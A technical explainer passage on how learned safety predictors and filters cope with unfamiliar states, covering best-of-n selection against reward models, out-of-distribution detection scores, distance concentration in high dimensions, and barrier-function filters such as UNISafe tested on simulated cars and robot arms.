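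"Dimension" can mean several things for text. An answer of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of about $10^{470}$ possible sequences, nearly all of them gibberish. Inside the network, each token becomes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the intrinsic dimension of these lists may be far lower. For concentrability, the length of the answer matters most, because the tokens' probability ratios multiply. If training makes every token of a 200-token answer 5 per cent more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times more likely. A reward model trained on the original model's answers may have had almost no similar answers in its training data.

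A simpler way to optimise is to sample $n$ answers from the original model and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the $n$ samples, so its probability rises by a factor of at most $n$, whatever its length. Concentrability relative to the original model is therefore at most $n$.

Even within that limit, picking the highest-scoring answer can make rare errors common. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in a thousand so badly that such an answer always wins. A single sample has this flaw 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 9.5 per cent for the best of 100 and 63 per cent for the best of 1,000. How quickly a real system degrades depends on how common and how large such errors are, and the reward model's average accuracy doesn't determine either.

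Drift is probably less severe for text than for steering, because a model can match a token exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues note that errors in imitating discrete actions grow at most polynomially with the horizon, and may not grow with it when the model is trained with the loss function commonly used for text. Those results concern imitation of an expert, so they no longer apply once engineers optimise the model against a learned score.

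## Does out-of-distribution detection itself get harder as dimension grows?

A detector that flags unfamiliar states is an obvious defence against drift and selection, but it has to learn what is familiar from the same recordings that contained too little evidence for the safety predictor. How much higher dimension degrades detection depends on the score the detector uses and on how many input variables change when something unfamiliar happens.

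### How detectors score an input

A detector computes a score and compares it with a threshold. Its input may be the state itself or a list of *features*, the numbers a trained network computes from an image shortly before its final output.

The *k-nearest-neighbour* score is the distance $r_k$ from the input to its $k$-th nearest training point. Setting $k$ above 1 prevents a single stray recording from making nearby inputs look familiar. The score requires no assumptions about the shape of the data, but it weights a given distance equally in every direction.

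*Mahalanobis distance* replaces the data points with a summary. The detector computes the data's mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The score is

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

roughly the number of standard deviations between the input $x$ and the mean. If the data have several classes, each class gets its own mean and the detector keeps the smallest distance. This assumes that the data form bell-shaped clouds. The ring-shaped data of Robey and colleagues break that assumption badly, because their mean lies in the hole of the ring. The score there is zero, although no expert went there. The matrix also takes data to estimate: it has 120 separate entries for 15 numbers and about 2.1 million for 2,048.

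A *density model* estimates how much probability the training distribution puts near each input, and a detector built on it flags inputs with low density. This method relies on unfamiliar inputs having low density, which can be false even when the model estimates density perfectly.

*Reconstruction error* is the difference between an input and an autoencoder's rebuilt version of it. It can reveal out-of-distribution inputs only if the network rebuilds them less accurately than inputs like those it trained on. The simplest autoencoder compresses an input by projecting it onto a flat surface through the data. It therefore rebuilds every point on that surface perfectly, including points far from any training example.

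*Ensemble disagreement*, the basis of MILO's penalty, is the variance of the predictions from several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. It assumes that the networks' predictions diverge wherever the data are sparse. This assumption can fail when the demonstrations contain only safe states, because the networks may all output "safe" everywhere.

### How researchers measure a detector's errors

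Two measures of detection performance are standard. *FPR95*, the false positive rate at 95 per cent recall, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. A lower FPR95 is better. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

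A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to an FPR95 of 43 per cent. FPR95 is usually more informative than AUROC for a safety model, although it still depends on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers chose to test.

### Distance concentration

Distance-based scores have a well-known weakness in high dimensions. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, studied a fixed number of data points, drawn independently, and a query point chosen independently of them. Let $D_m$ be the distance from the query to a random data point when there are $m$ dimensions. Their condition is that, for some constant $p>0$,

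$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{D_m^{\,p}}{E[D_m^{\,p}]}\right)=0.$$

If the spread of the distances becomes negligible relative to their average as dimension grows, then for any $\epsilon>0$, the probability that the farthest data point is at most $1+\epsilon$ times as far away as the nearest one approaches 1. This effect is called *distance concentration*.

Independent, uniformly spread coordinates meet the condition. The squared difference between two random values on an axis of length 1 has mean 1/6 and variance 7/180. The squared distance in $m$ dimensions is the sum of $m$ such terms, so its relative variance is $1.4/m$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows. Independence isn't necessary. Distances also concentrate in an example from Beyer and colleagues where every coordinate is correlated with every other and each new one varies more than the last.

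The theorem describes a limit as dimension grows, so the paper also reports simulations with a million uniform points. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest. That ratio fell to about ten in 10 dimensions and 4 in 20 dimensions. The 10,000 states of the running example show a similar decline. With one vehicle, a typical data point is about 30 times as far from a new state as the nearest one. The ratio is about 7 with two vehicles and 3 with five.

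### Data that escape it

Beyer and colleagues stress that neighbours can still be meaningful in high dimensions, for example when the data form tight clusters. A query that falls inside a cluster is much closer to that cluster's points than to the rest. Asking which cluster is nearest may be meaningless for a query outside every cluster, because they are all about equally far away. That matters for a search engine, but a detector only has to establish that the query is far from all of them.

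The contrast between near and far points can also persist when the data have few underlying degrees of freedom. When Beyer and colleagues placed both data and queries on a two-dimensional plane, the contrast stayed at its two-dimensional level, even with 100 coordinates. This helps with detecting faults. If ordinary driving fills a low-dimensional set densely, familiar states have very close neighbours, so a jammed wheel stands out once it pushes the state off the set by more than the usual spacing.

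Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved the converse of the 1999 theorem. If the sample is large enough for the average distance to lie between the smallest and the largest, distances concentrate only if their relative variance vanishes. They then worked out when the relative variance does not vanish for data in which each feature is a weighted sum of a few shared factors plus independent noise. With one normally distributed factor that contributes as much variance to each feature as the noise does, their formula gives a relative variance of 0.5 however many features there are. If only half the features contain the factor, it is 0.22. But if only ten features contain the factor and more and more pure-noise features are added, the relative variance falls to zero.

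von Brünken and Zimek write that intrinsic dimension explains concentration better than the number of attributes does. That is a useful guide with exceptions in both directions. Durrant and Kabán found cases with unlimited numbers of shared factors and no concentration, because the features remained richly correlated. Beyer and colleagues point to the corners of a high-dimensional cube, which are isolated points and so have a fractal dimension of zero, yet are among the worst data for nearest-neighbour search.

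### Irrelevant numbers hide the relevant ones

Concentration is easily confused with the problem of irrelevant attributes concealing relevant information. In *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) list the two separately and complain that people lump several difficulties together as the "curse of dimensionality". Irrelevant attributes are probably the bigger worry for safety models.

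Suppose conditions suit Mahalanobis distance perfectly: familiar inputs consist of $m$ independent, normally distributed numbers with standard deviation 1, and the detector knows this distribution exactly. The squared score is then a sum of $m$ squares, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2m}$. A fault that shifts one number by 3 standard deviations raises the average squared score by 9 whatever $m$ is, so it becomes harder to detect as $m$ grows. A change that shifts every number by 1 raises the average by $m$, which grows faster than $\sqrt{2m}$, so it becomes easier to detect.

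| Numbers in the input | FPR95 if one number shifts by 3 | FPR95 if every number shifts by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 73% |
| 6 | 41% | 60% |
| 15 | 59% | 32% |
| 100 | 84% | under 0.1% |

Extra dimensions make a widespread change easier to detect and a local one harder. Heavy rain that alters how all five vehicles move is a widespread change. A jammed steering column affects perhaps one or two of the 15 state variables, and the detector misses more than half of such faults. It already has the exact distribution of familiar states, so more data wouldn't help.

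Checking fewer numbers at a time helps. If the detector checks each of the 15 numbers separately, with limits set so that it still accepts 95 per cent of familiar states, its miss rate for the single fault falls from 59 to 45 per cent. With 100 numbers, it falls from 84 to 65 per cent. Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues (2009), in *Outlier Detection in Axis-Parallel Subspaces of High Dimensional Data*, built a detector on a similar idea. It uses a point's neighbours to choose a subset of the coordinates, then measures how far the point deviates from those neighbours within that subset. They report that it beat methods that use all coordinates at once.

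### A bound on the estimated density gap

Ghosal and colleagues, whose calculation for 2,048 dimensions appeared earlier, also proved a theorem about nearest-neighbour detection. It treats the distance $r_k$ as a way of estimating density. If a ball of radius $r_k$ around an input has volume $V$ and there are $N$ training points, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{k-1}{NV},$$

which is roughly the share of the data inside the ball divided by the ball's volume.

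The estimate has two sources of error. The ball must hold a share $k/N$ of the data, so in $m$ dimensions its radius is of order $(k/N)^{1/m}$, and the density may change over that distance. The estimate also uses only $k$ points, which adds a random relative error of about $k^{-1/2}$.

Now divide the inputs into a part where the true density is above some level and a part where it is below. Let $\Delta(m)$ be the difference in average density between the two parts, and $\hat\Delta(m)$ the same difference computed from the estimates. The theorem states that

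$$\hat\Delta(m)\ \ge\ \Delta(m)-O\left(\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{1/m}+k^{-1/2}\right),$$

where $O$ hides a constant factor. The table uses $N=50{,}000$ and, in its middle columns, $k=10$. Its last column comes from Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, the work on which the theorem relies. They proved that no method of estimating density can have a worst-case error that shrinks faster than $N^{-1/(m+2)}$, if the density's slope is bounded and nothing else is known about its shape.

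| Dimensions $m$ | $(k/N)^{1/m}$ | Both error terms | $N^{-1/(m+2)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 1.23 | 0.90 |

In two dimensions, nearly all the error comes from using only ten neighbours, and a larger $k$ would reduce it. In 100 dimensions, the error comes from the size of the ball that contains the neighbours, and no choice of $k$ gives a good estimate. Halving the rate in the last column takes 16 times as much data at $m=2$, about 4,100 times as much at $m=10$ and about $5\times10^{30}$ times as much at $m=100$.

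Shrinking $m$ as far as possible would be a mistake, because the true gap $\Delta(m)$ can shrink too. For example, if a detector for two vehicles keeps the four position coordinates but drops the two headings, it has fewer dimensions to cover. But two cars driving side by side and two cars about to turn into each other can then produce identical inputs, and no amount of data lets the detector separate them.

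The theorem gives only a lower limit on the estimated gap. When the error term exceeds the true gap, the theorem gives no guarantee, but that doesn't prove that detection fails. The hidden constant can also be large, because the proof divides the error by the probability of the rarer part, which multiplies the error by 20 if that part holds 5 per cent of the data. The averages in the proof weight each input by its training density, so the "out-of-distribution" inputs are rare examples from the training source, and an input that this source could never produce has no weight.

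Zhao and Lai's conditions also matter here. The bound that Ghosal and colleagues use assumes that the density never falls below some positive level within a bounded region. Where the density fades towards zero, the ball around a remote input becomes so large that its average density may differ greatly from the density at its centre. The estimates are therefore worst in sparse regions, where they matter most for detection. Some of this error is acceptable because a detector only has to rank inputs by familiarity, and $r_k$ keeps growing as an input moves away from all the data.

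### Does using fewer features help?

To test their idea, Ghosal and colleagues trained an image classifier to score each class using only the quarter of its 342 features that contribute most to that class. They call the method *subspace nearest neighbour* (SNN). The familiar images came from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the unfamiliar ones from six other collections. SNN reduced average FPR95 from 47.21 per cent with ordinary nearest-neighbour detection to 31.25 per cent, and raised AUROC from 85.3 to 90.8 per cent.

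That was a large gain for its time, but the theorem explains little of it. With the 20 neighbours that SNN used, cutting 342 features to 85 lowers $(k/N)^{1/m}$ only from 0.98 to 0.91. In Ghosal and colleagues' formula, the distance at test time still uses the network's whole feature vector, so the restriction works by changing what the network learns. Most of the benefit came from which features the network relied on. In their comparison of selection rules, training with randomly chosen features gave an FPR95 of 42.2 per cent, and training with the least relevant ones gave 64.0 per cent, which was worse than no restriction.

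The gain also varied. On a different network, ResNet-50, FPR95 fell only from 53.1 to 46.0 per cent. Keeping just 5 per cent of the features worked best for that network but made detection worse on the first one. In a harder test, the familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from the similar CIFAR-100. SNN accepted 50.1 per cent of the unfamiliar images, against 58.3 for ordinary nearest neighbours. But it lost its advantage over the best alternative, a simple score computed from the classifier's outputs, which accepted 50.6 per cent. For a vehicle, the closest equivalent to this test is detecting states just beyond the edge of the data.

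*Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) tested nearest-neighbour detection on driving scenes, where the detector must find the pixels of an unknown object, such as an animal on the road. It used networks trained to label every pixel, compared the features of each small patch with 100,000 reference features from the training images, and scored the patch by its average distance to the three closest. The table gives *average precision*, which summarises over all thresholds what share of the flagged pixels were unfamiliar, so higher is better.

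| Network | Features per patch | Score from the network's outputs | Nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,024 | 28.6 | 27.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 384 | 40.0 | 40.9 |
| MiT-B2 | 512 | 69.6 | 72.6 |
| ViT-S | 384 | 56.4 | 79.5 |

The distances still varied, even with hundreds of features. The number of features can't explain the results either, since ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S have the same number and very different scores. When Galesso and colleagues trained versions with fewer features, ConvNeXt-T's detection improved considerably, but ViT-S worked best with its full number of features. Switching to a distance function that is supposed to resist concentration made almost no difference.

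They suspect that the arrangement of the features matters. MiT-B2 and ViT-S are transformers, which compute their features in separate groups called heads, and each head can attend to different parts of the image. With the total fixed at 384 features, going from one head to six raised ViT's average precision from 45 to 80. Splitting ConvNeXt's features into three groups raised it from 31 to 44, but with six groups it was only 34. The ViT versions with more heads also labelled ordinary pixels better, so grouping alone may not explain their improvement. ConvNeXt's labelling hardly changed, so its improvement is better evidence that grouping itself helps.

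Galesso and colleagues conclude that high dimension harms nearest-neighbour detection, though not catastrophically, and the results support that. The results also show that a single ranking of detectors would be misleading. On a benchmark of small road obstacles, their combined score reached an average precision of 72.7, while a method that hides part of the image, redraws it from its surroundings and measures the reconstruction error reached 81.5. That method was designed for road obstacles, and theirs works at a coarser resolution. All these comparisons date from 2022 and 2023, so they are better evidence about what makes detection hard than about which detector is best today.

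### Why a density model can prefer unfamiliar inputs

Density models have a separate problem in high dimensions, even if they have learned the training distribution exactly. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region can have a very high density and still almost never contain a sample, because its volume is so small.

Suppose a model treats a 32-by-32 colour image as 3,072 independent numbers, each following a bell curve around mid-grey with standard deviation 1. The logarithm of the density of an image $x$ is then a constant minus $\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2$, where $x$ is measured from mid-grey. Plain grey therefore has the highest density, about $10^{667}$ times that of a typical training image, yet the training source will almost never produce anything like it. Unfamiliar images with half the usual contrast typically have a density about $10^{500}$ times that of the training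 images, so a detector that flags low densities would accept them.

Real image models are far more flexible, but the same thing can happen to them. A model trained on varied, detailed photographs must spread its probability over an enormous range of pixel patterns. If smoother, more predictable images fall within that range, the model can assign each one a higher density than the photographs it trained on.

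Suppose that, over many recordings of five vehicles, each vehicle's average position is the middle of the field. If engineers fit a bell-shaped density to the 15 numbers describing the vehicles, it peaks where all five are on that same spot. This state would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero and about 1,800 times the density of a typical recorded state.

A two-sided test, which flags densities that are too high as well as too low, catches the grey image and the low-contrast ones. But it still reduces each image's 3,072 numbers to one. An image that is three-quarters plain grey, with twice the usual contrast in the remaining quarter, has about the same density as a training image and would pass about two times in three.

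Density also depends on how engineers encode the state. If recorded speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres per second, a model of speed gives them all the same density. A model of squared speed, which is proportional to braking distance, fitted to the same recordings gives 1 metre per second ten times the density of 10 metres per second. Low density therefore can't define unfamiliarity unless someone has already chosen the right variables.

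### What no detector can learn from familiar data alone

Whatever score a detector uses, it cannot always classify an input correctly if familiar and unfamiliar sources can both produce that input. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, derive a condition that any learnable detection problem must meet and use it to prove that learning is impossible in several settings. They add that some assumptions of these impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

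*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines which assumptions make OOD detection solvable. The learner sees only in-distribution examples and must, with high probability, get its error rate below any chosen level. Under the stronger of the paper's two definitions of success, a fixed number of examples is enough for every problem of a given type. Under the weaker one, the learner always succeeds eventually, but the amount of data it needs can't be known in advance.

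| Assumption | Can a detector learn at all? | Is there a limit on the data needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | No | No |
| They are always more than a distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a bounded width |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a bounded width |
| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
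| The same, and the familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No, even with a bounded width |

An earlier theorem ruled out a fixed data requirement for detectors of limited complexity under the assumption in the first row. Garov and Chaudhuri extend this result to every detector and to the weaker kind of success. The result holds because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many explanations. A gap between recorded states may be normal traffic that nobody recorded, or it may be where the unfamiliar states lie, and the examples are the same either way.

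Assuming a minimum distance $\tau$ removes that ambiguity near the data. Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure accepts an input only if it is familiar under every explanation consistent with the examples. With a gap of $\tau$, this means accepting every input within $\tau$ of some training point, which is nearest-neighbour detection with $k=1$. The accepted region is the union of the balls of radius $\tau$ around the training points, whose share of the space shrinks quickly with dimension.

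A detector that accepts only the grid cells containing a recorded state never accepts an unfamiliar input, so missing data can cause only false alarms. If ordinary two-vehicle traffic is spread evenly over the field and the detector has 10,000 recorded states, it will flag 99 per cent of that traffic. Engineers could enlarge the accepted region until the false alarms stopped, but for five vehicles the detector would then also accept unfamiliar states that differ from a recorded one by 1.4 metres in every position coordinate and 50 degrees in every heading.

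Whether there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar states depends on how the system leaves the region covered by the data. A sensor that suddenly reports zeros may move the input far from the data in one step. Drift leaves no gap because the vehicle moves away from the data continuously, so no distance threshold separates familiar states from unfamiliar ones.

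## What can a safety model do once it detects an unfamiliar state?

Engineers can use an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector as an alarm that stops the system or calls a person. They can also treat OOD states as failures, so that the safety filter steers the system away before it reaches them. Or they can do without a detector and train the safety predictor to be pessimistic about states away from the data.

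### Why an alarm can come too late

Seo and colleagues ran several tests on a simulated car that drives at 1 metre per second and turns by at most 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres. In one test the safe region is a corridor 1.2 metres wide. A car on the centre line that points straight at one edge is 0.6 metres from it but needs 0.8 metres to turn away, so no steering can keep it inside the corridor. An alarm is useful to a car on this course only if it sounds at least 0.8 seconds (16 simulator time steps) before the car would reach the edge.

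Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) call a state like this car's "potentially unsafe" in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*. They assume that the unavoidable violation follows within a fixed number of steps, so a planner that looks that far ahead has a chance of avoiding such states. In the corridor, a car that can no longer turn away crosses the edge within about 1.3 seconds however it steers, so 26 steps are enough. But the planner needs a model to predict what each action leads to, and a model learned from the same recordings is least reliable in the states that set off the alarm.

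Stopping also has to be safe. A robot arm can usually freeze where it is, but an aircraft can't.

### Marking unfamiliar states as unsafe

A filter can act earlier by treating the edge of the data like an obstacle. In *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) train a function like a control barrier function (CBF) whose safe set is meant to be the region that safe demonstrations cover. They have no unsafe examples, so they generate some. They first fit a behaviour-cloning policy that assigns a probability density to every action in every state. At each recorded state, they draw random actions, keep those with a density below a threshold, and predict the state each would lead to one time step later. They use these predicted states as the unsafe examples.

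Apart from weights and averaging, the loss is

$$[\epsilon-h(x_{\text{safe}})]^+ + [\epsilon+h(x_{\text{OOD}})]^+ + [\epsilon-\dot h(x_{\text{safe}},u)-\alpha(h(x_{\text{safe}}))]^+,$$

where $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative values with zero and $\epsilon$ is a small margin that can differ between terms. The first term pushes $h$ above zero at recorded states and the second pushes it below zero at the made-up ones. The third penalises $h$ if a recorded action breaks the CBF condition. A low loss doesn't prove that the condition holds between samples, so the result is not a certificate. And because the made-up states are only one step from the data, everything farther out is left to extrapolation.

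Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated tasks with camera images as input and report that it kept the system closer to the demonstrations and made it safer. Tabbara and Sibai (2025) later got less favourable results in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, where they tested it on a robot that moves in a plane around a round obstacle. With a hand-written controller that heads for the goal, the robot collided in every run.

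They attribute the result to contradictory labels. An action that is rare in one recorded state may lead to a state that another trajectory visited, which is then labeled both safe and unsafe. Their dataset held up to 400,000 states, and the test runs started in a square 23 units wide. If the recorded states filled roughly the same square, each square unit held hundreds of them, while one step could move the robot by 0.3 units along each axis. Nearly every made-up state would then have landed among recorded ones, so the density of the data would have hurt this method.

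Tabbara and Sibai also tried an extreme version that labels the outcome of every random action as unsafe, whatever its density. They tested it on two simulated robots, a swimmer and a hopper, which have to stay below a speed limit. Averaged over five controllers, the swimmer's time over the limit rose from about 30 time steps per run without a filter to about 138 with it, and the hopper's rose from about 15 to about 20. A larger network didn't fix this. The filter chooses actions using the slope of $h$, and contradictory labels probably leave that slope pointing in arbitrary directions.

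### Lowering the score without a label

Tabbara and Sibai's own method, the *conservative CBF*, lowers the scores of unfamiliar states without calling them unsafe. It needs recordings with both safe and unsafe states. To the usual loss terms it adds, for each recorded safe state, a penalty on the predicted outcomes $x'_v$ of random actions $v$:

$$\tau\ln\sum_v \exp\left(\frac{h(x'_v)}{\tau}\right).$$

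This is a smoothed version of the highest score among those outcomes. If three outcomes score 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, they receive 47, 35 and 17 per cent of the downward push with $\tau=0.7$, the setting for the plane. With $\tau=0.1$, the highest-scoring outcome receives 88 per cent. The ordinary loss pushes a penalised outcome's score back up if the outcome coincides with a recorded safe state, but not if it lies where there is no data.

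The idea comes from *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which learns a policy from fixed data. CQL lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data and raises the value of the recorded action. Tabbara and Sibai left out the second step so that the safe and unsafe labels would decide where $h$ crosses zero. When they restored it, the average collision rate in a camera version of the obstacle task rose from 1.3 to 46.7 per cent.

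The table compares the filters with two controllers that imitate the recordings. A run can both collide and reach the goal.

| Filter | Plane: reached goal | Plane: collided | Camera: reached goal | Camera: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 14.1% | 95.0% | 29.0% |
| Ordinary learned CBF | 94.5% | 0% | 73.0% | 11.0% |
| In-distribution barrier function | 8.7% | 1.7% | 97.0% | 12.0% |
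| Conservative CBF | 94.1% | 0% | 90.0% | 0% |

In the plane, the extra term made no difference, because an ordinary CBF already prevented every collision. The term helped in the camera task, although each result there comes from only 50 runs. With the hand-written controller, the conservative CBF had collisions in 4 per cent of those runs, the ordinary one in 20 per cent and the in-distribution one in 80 per cent. That controller doesn't imitate the recordings, so it probably produces more actions that are missing from the data.

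The conservative CBF cut the average cost from 1.49 to 0.59 for the swimmer and from 0.74 to 0.31 for the hopper, with little loss of reward. A cost of 0.59 still means about 12 time steps over the limit in each run. Tabbara and Sibai also picked the best settings for each filter, but engineers with only a fixed dataset may have no trial runs to guide that choice.

### Learning only from recorded actions

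Both of these methods rely on a learned model to predict where unrecorded actions lead. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, avoid this while training the barrier. They start from a rule that works backwards from failure:

$$h(x_t)=\min\left\{\ell(x_t),\ \max_u h(x_{t+1})\right\},$$

where $\ell$ is the present margin to failure. A state is only as safe as its present margin or the best next state it can reach, whichever is worse. The car that points at the edge from the centre of the corridor has a present margin of 0.6 metres, but all its possible futures cross the edge, so $h$ is negative. A function that gave every state the same low score would also satisfy the rule, so the training target mixes in a little of the present margin at each step.

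Taking the maximum over actions can cause the selection error described earlier, so Tayal and colleagues use only the recorded next state. An ordinary fit would then average over good and bad recorded actions and underrate states where some drivers blundered. To correct for this, they use an *expectile* loss, which weights the squared error by $\tau$ when $h$ is too low and by $1-\tau$ when it is too high. (This $\tau$ is unrelated to the one above.) Suppose four recordings pass through nearly the same state, and the next states score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The average is 0.2, but with $\tau=0.9$ the fitted value is 0.4, which is closer to the best recorded outcome.

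Tayal and colleagues tested controllers on a simulated car with a three-dimensional state and one fixed obstacle. A behaviour-cloning controller stayed safe in 48.9 per cent of runs. An in-distribution barrier function raised this to 92.9 per cent, a conservative control barrier function (CBF) to 93.6 and V-OCBF to 98.3. When they trained the barrier inside a learned dynamics model instead, the figure was 94.6 per cent, which supports their warning about imagined actions. They also report that V-OCBF had the fewest violations on five simulated robots with larger states. Their results give less support to their claim that conservative CBFs substantially underestimate the safe region, which by their own measure was 90.9 per cent for the conservative CBF and 92.6 per cent for V-OCBF.

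V-OCBF still uses a learned dynamics model at runtime to determine which actions satisfy the CBF condition. More importantly, its loss has no term for states away from the data. If a gust or a fault takes the car to such a state, the filter acts on the network's extrapolation, and nothing marks the state as unfamiliar.

### UNISafe: checking the imagined step

Seo and colleagues train their safety filter inside a learned model, but teach it to avoid states where that model is unreliable. Their method, UNISafe, starts with a *world model*. An encoder compresses camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state, a dynamics model predicts the next latent state after each action, and a classifier recognises visible failures. The filter learns from runs that the world model generates.

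A detector has to check the latent state together with the action, not just the predicted state. The world model tends to predict states that resemble its training data, even when the action leads somewhere new. For example, no recording had entered the forbidden region, and the model imagined the car jumping out of it into a state that was both familiar and safe. In the corridor test, a filter with a density score for latent states alone judged 44 per cent of unsafe states safe. Adding the action to the score reduced this to 13 per cent.

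UNISafe scores each step by the disagreement among five or ten small networks that predict the next latent state. Each network outputs a bell curve $\hat f_k$, with a mean and a spread. The score is

$$u=H\left(\frac1K\sum_k \hat f_k\right)-\frac1K\sum_k H(\hat f_k),$$

where $H$ is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide curve, the outcome is noisy but the networks agree, and the score is zero. If each predicts a narrow curve in a different place, the score is high. In this way UNISafe tries to separate epistemic uncertainty from inherent randomness.

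When two networks each predict a single number with the same spread, the score is 0.12 if their means are one standard deviation apart and 0.67 if they are four apart. It can never exceed $\ln 2\approx0.69$. But small differences add up over many dimensions. The latent state in the robot-arm tasks has 1,536 numbers, and if the two networks' means differed by just a tenth of a standard deviation in each, the score would be 0.67. The raw score therefore has no natural cut-off, and the researchers have to calibrate a threshold $\epsilon$.

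They then extend the definition of failure. The margin becomes

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\ell(z)$ is the classifier's margin for the latent state $z$ and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. It is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the step's uncertainty exceeds the threshold. UNISafe applies the same backward rule as V-OCBF to this margin, a procedure called *reachability analysis*. A state therefore counts as unsafe if every sequence of actions leads either to a known failure or to an unreliable prediction, and the filter can turn the car while there is still room.

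The filter judges a proposed action by the safety value of the predicted next state. If the fallback action's uncertainty is above the threshold, the system halts and should ask for help. In a Jenga demonstration, the system did not halt when the target block was a new colour, because its predictions stayed reliable, but it did halt when the scene changed more.

### What UNISafe's tests found

Seo and colleagues could compute whether each state of the simulated car was safe. In the corridor test, the recordings were 1,000 safe trajectories that never left the corridor, so the filter had to infer danger from uncertainty alone. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states.

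| Threshold | Safe states judged safe | Unsafe states judged safe | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As calibrated | 93% | 5% | 0.94 |
| Raised by 0.3 | 98% | 57% | 0.71 |
| Lowered by 0.3 | 85% | 4% | 0.90 |

The score can't exceed about 2.3 with the ten networks used here, so 0.3 is a fairly large shift. A threshold that is too strict takes away some of the car's freedom, while one that is too loose makes most unsafe states look safe. The choice of score mattered less. Plain variance between the networks' predictions reached 0.93, probably because the simulated car has little randomness to separate out.

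A second test put a round obstacle in the middle of the field and used 1,000 expert trajectories and 50 random ones, some of which crashed. A filter that guarded only against recorded failures classified 30 per cent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 per cent for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starts, where the car was safe but pointed at the obstacle, UNISafe kept it safe in 82 per cent of runs and the other filter in 63 per cent. Across all roughly 10,000 possible safe starts, however, the figures were 97 and 98 per cent respectively, so UNISafe's benefit was confined to the difficult ones.

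The researchers also used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the field, because that area was unfamiliar but harmless. A deployed filter wouldn't have information about which unfamiliar places are harmless.

The harder tests used a robot arm. In simulation, the arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The world model learned from 3,000 recorded attempts, and each filter was tested from 1,000 random starts.

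| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with plain variance | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

Adding OOD failures cut the failure rate by a third but led to five times as many interventions. The plain-variance version failed slightly less often than UNISafe, but mainly because it often did not finish. Among runs that ended in success or failure, 25 per cent failed with plain variance and 22 per cent with UNISafe.

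UNISafe's advantage grew when the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. Without a filter, 52 per cent of runs failed, compared with 49 per cent with the known-failures filter and 22 per cent with UNISafe. With another controller, trained by imitation on the standard blocks, the known-failures filter raised the failure rate from 44 to 51 per cent. UNISafe lowered it to 15 per cent but left 28 per cent of runs unfinished.

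Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower, using a real robot arm. The tower fell in 82 per cent of replays with the known-failures filter and 8 per cent with UNISafe. The replays tested whether each filter could interrupt a bad sequence, but they did not test whether the arm could still finish its task.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

UNISafe sets its threshold by *conformal prediction*, a method that gives a statistical guarantee without assuming a particular distribution of scores. For Jenga, the researchers held back 30 recorded trajectories and scored each one by the 90th percentile of the uncertainty across its steps. They set the threshold at the 28th smallest score, because $0.9\times(30+1)=27.9$, which rounds up to 28.

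The score of a new trajectory from the same source is equally likely to fall at any of the 31 possible ranks among the others, so it is at or below the threshold with probability at least $28/31$, or 90.3 per cent. If it is, at least 90 per cent of the trajectory's steps pass as familiar, so a familiar trajectory of 200 steps may set off 20 false alarms and still satisfy the guarantee. Scoring each trajectory by its most uncertain step would be stricter, but Seo and colleagues found that this pushed the threshold so high that the detector missed more OOD steps.

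The 90.3 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets. With only 30 trajectories, an unlucky set can make the threshold noticeably too low. The formula that Seo and colleagues quote for this variation gives about a 4 per cent chance that more than one in five familiar trajectories will exceed the threshold.

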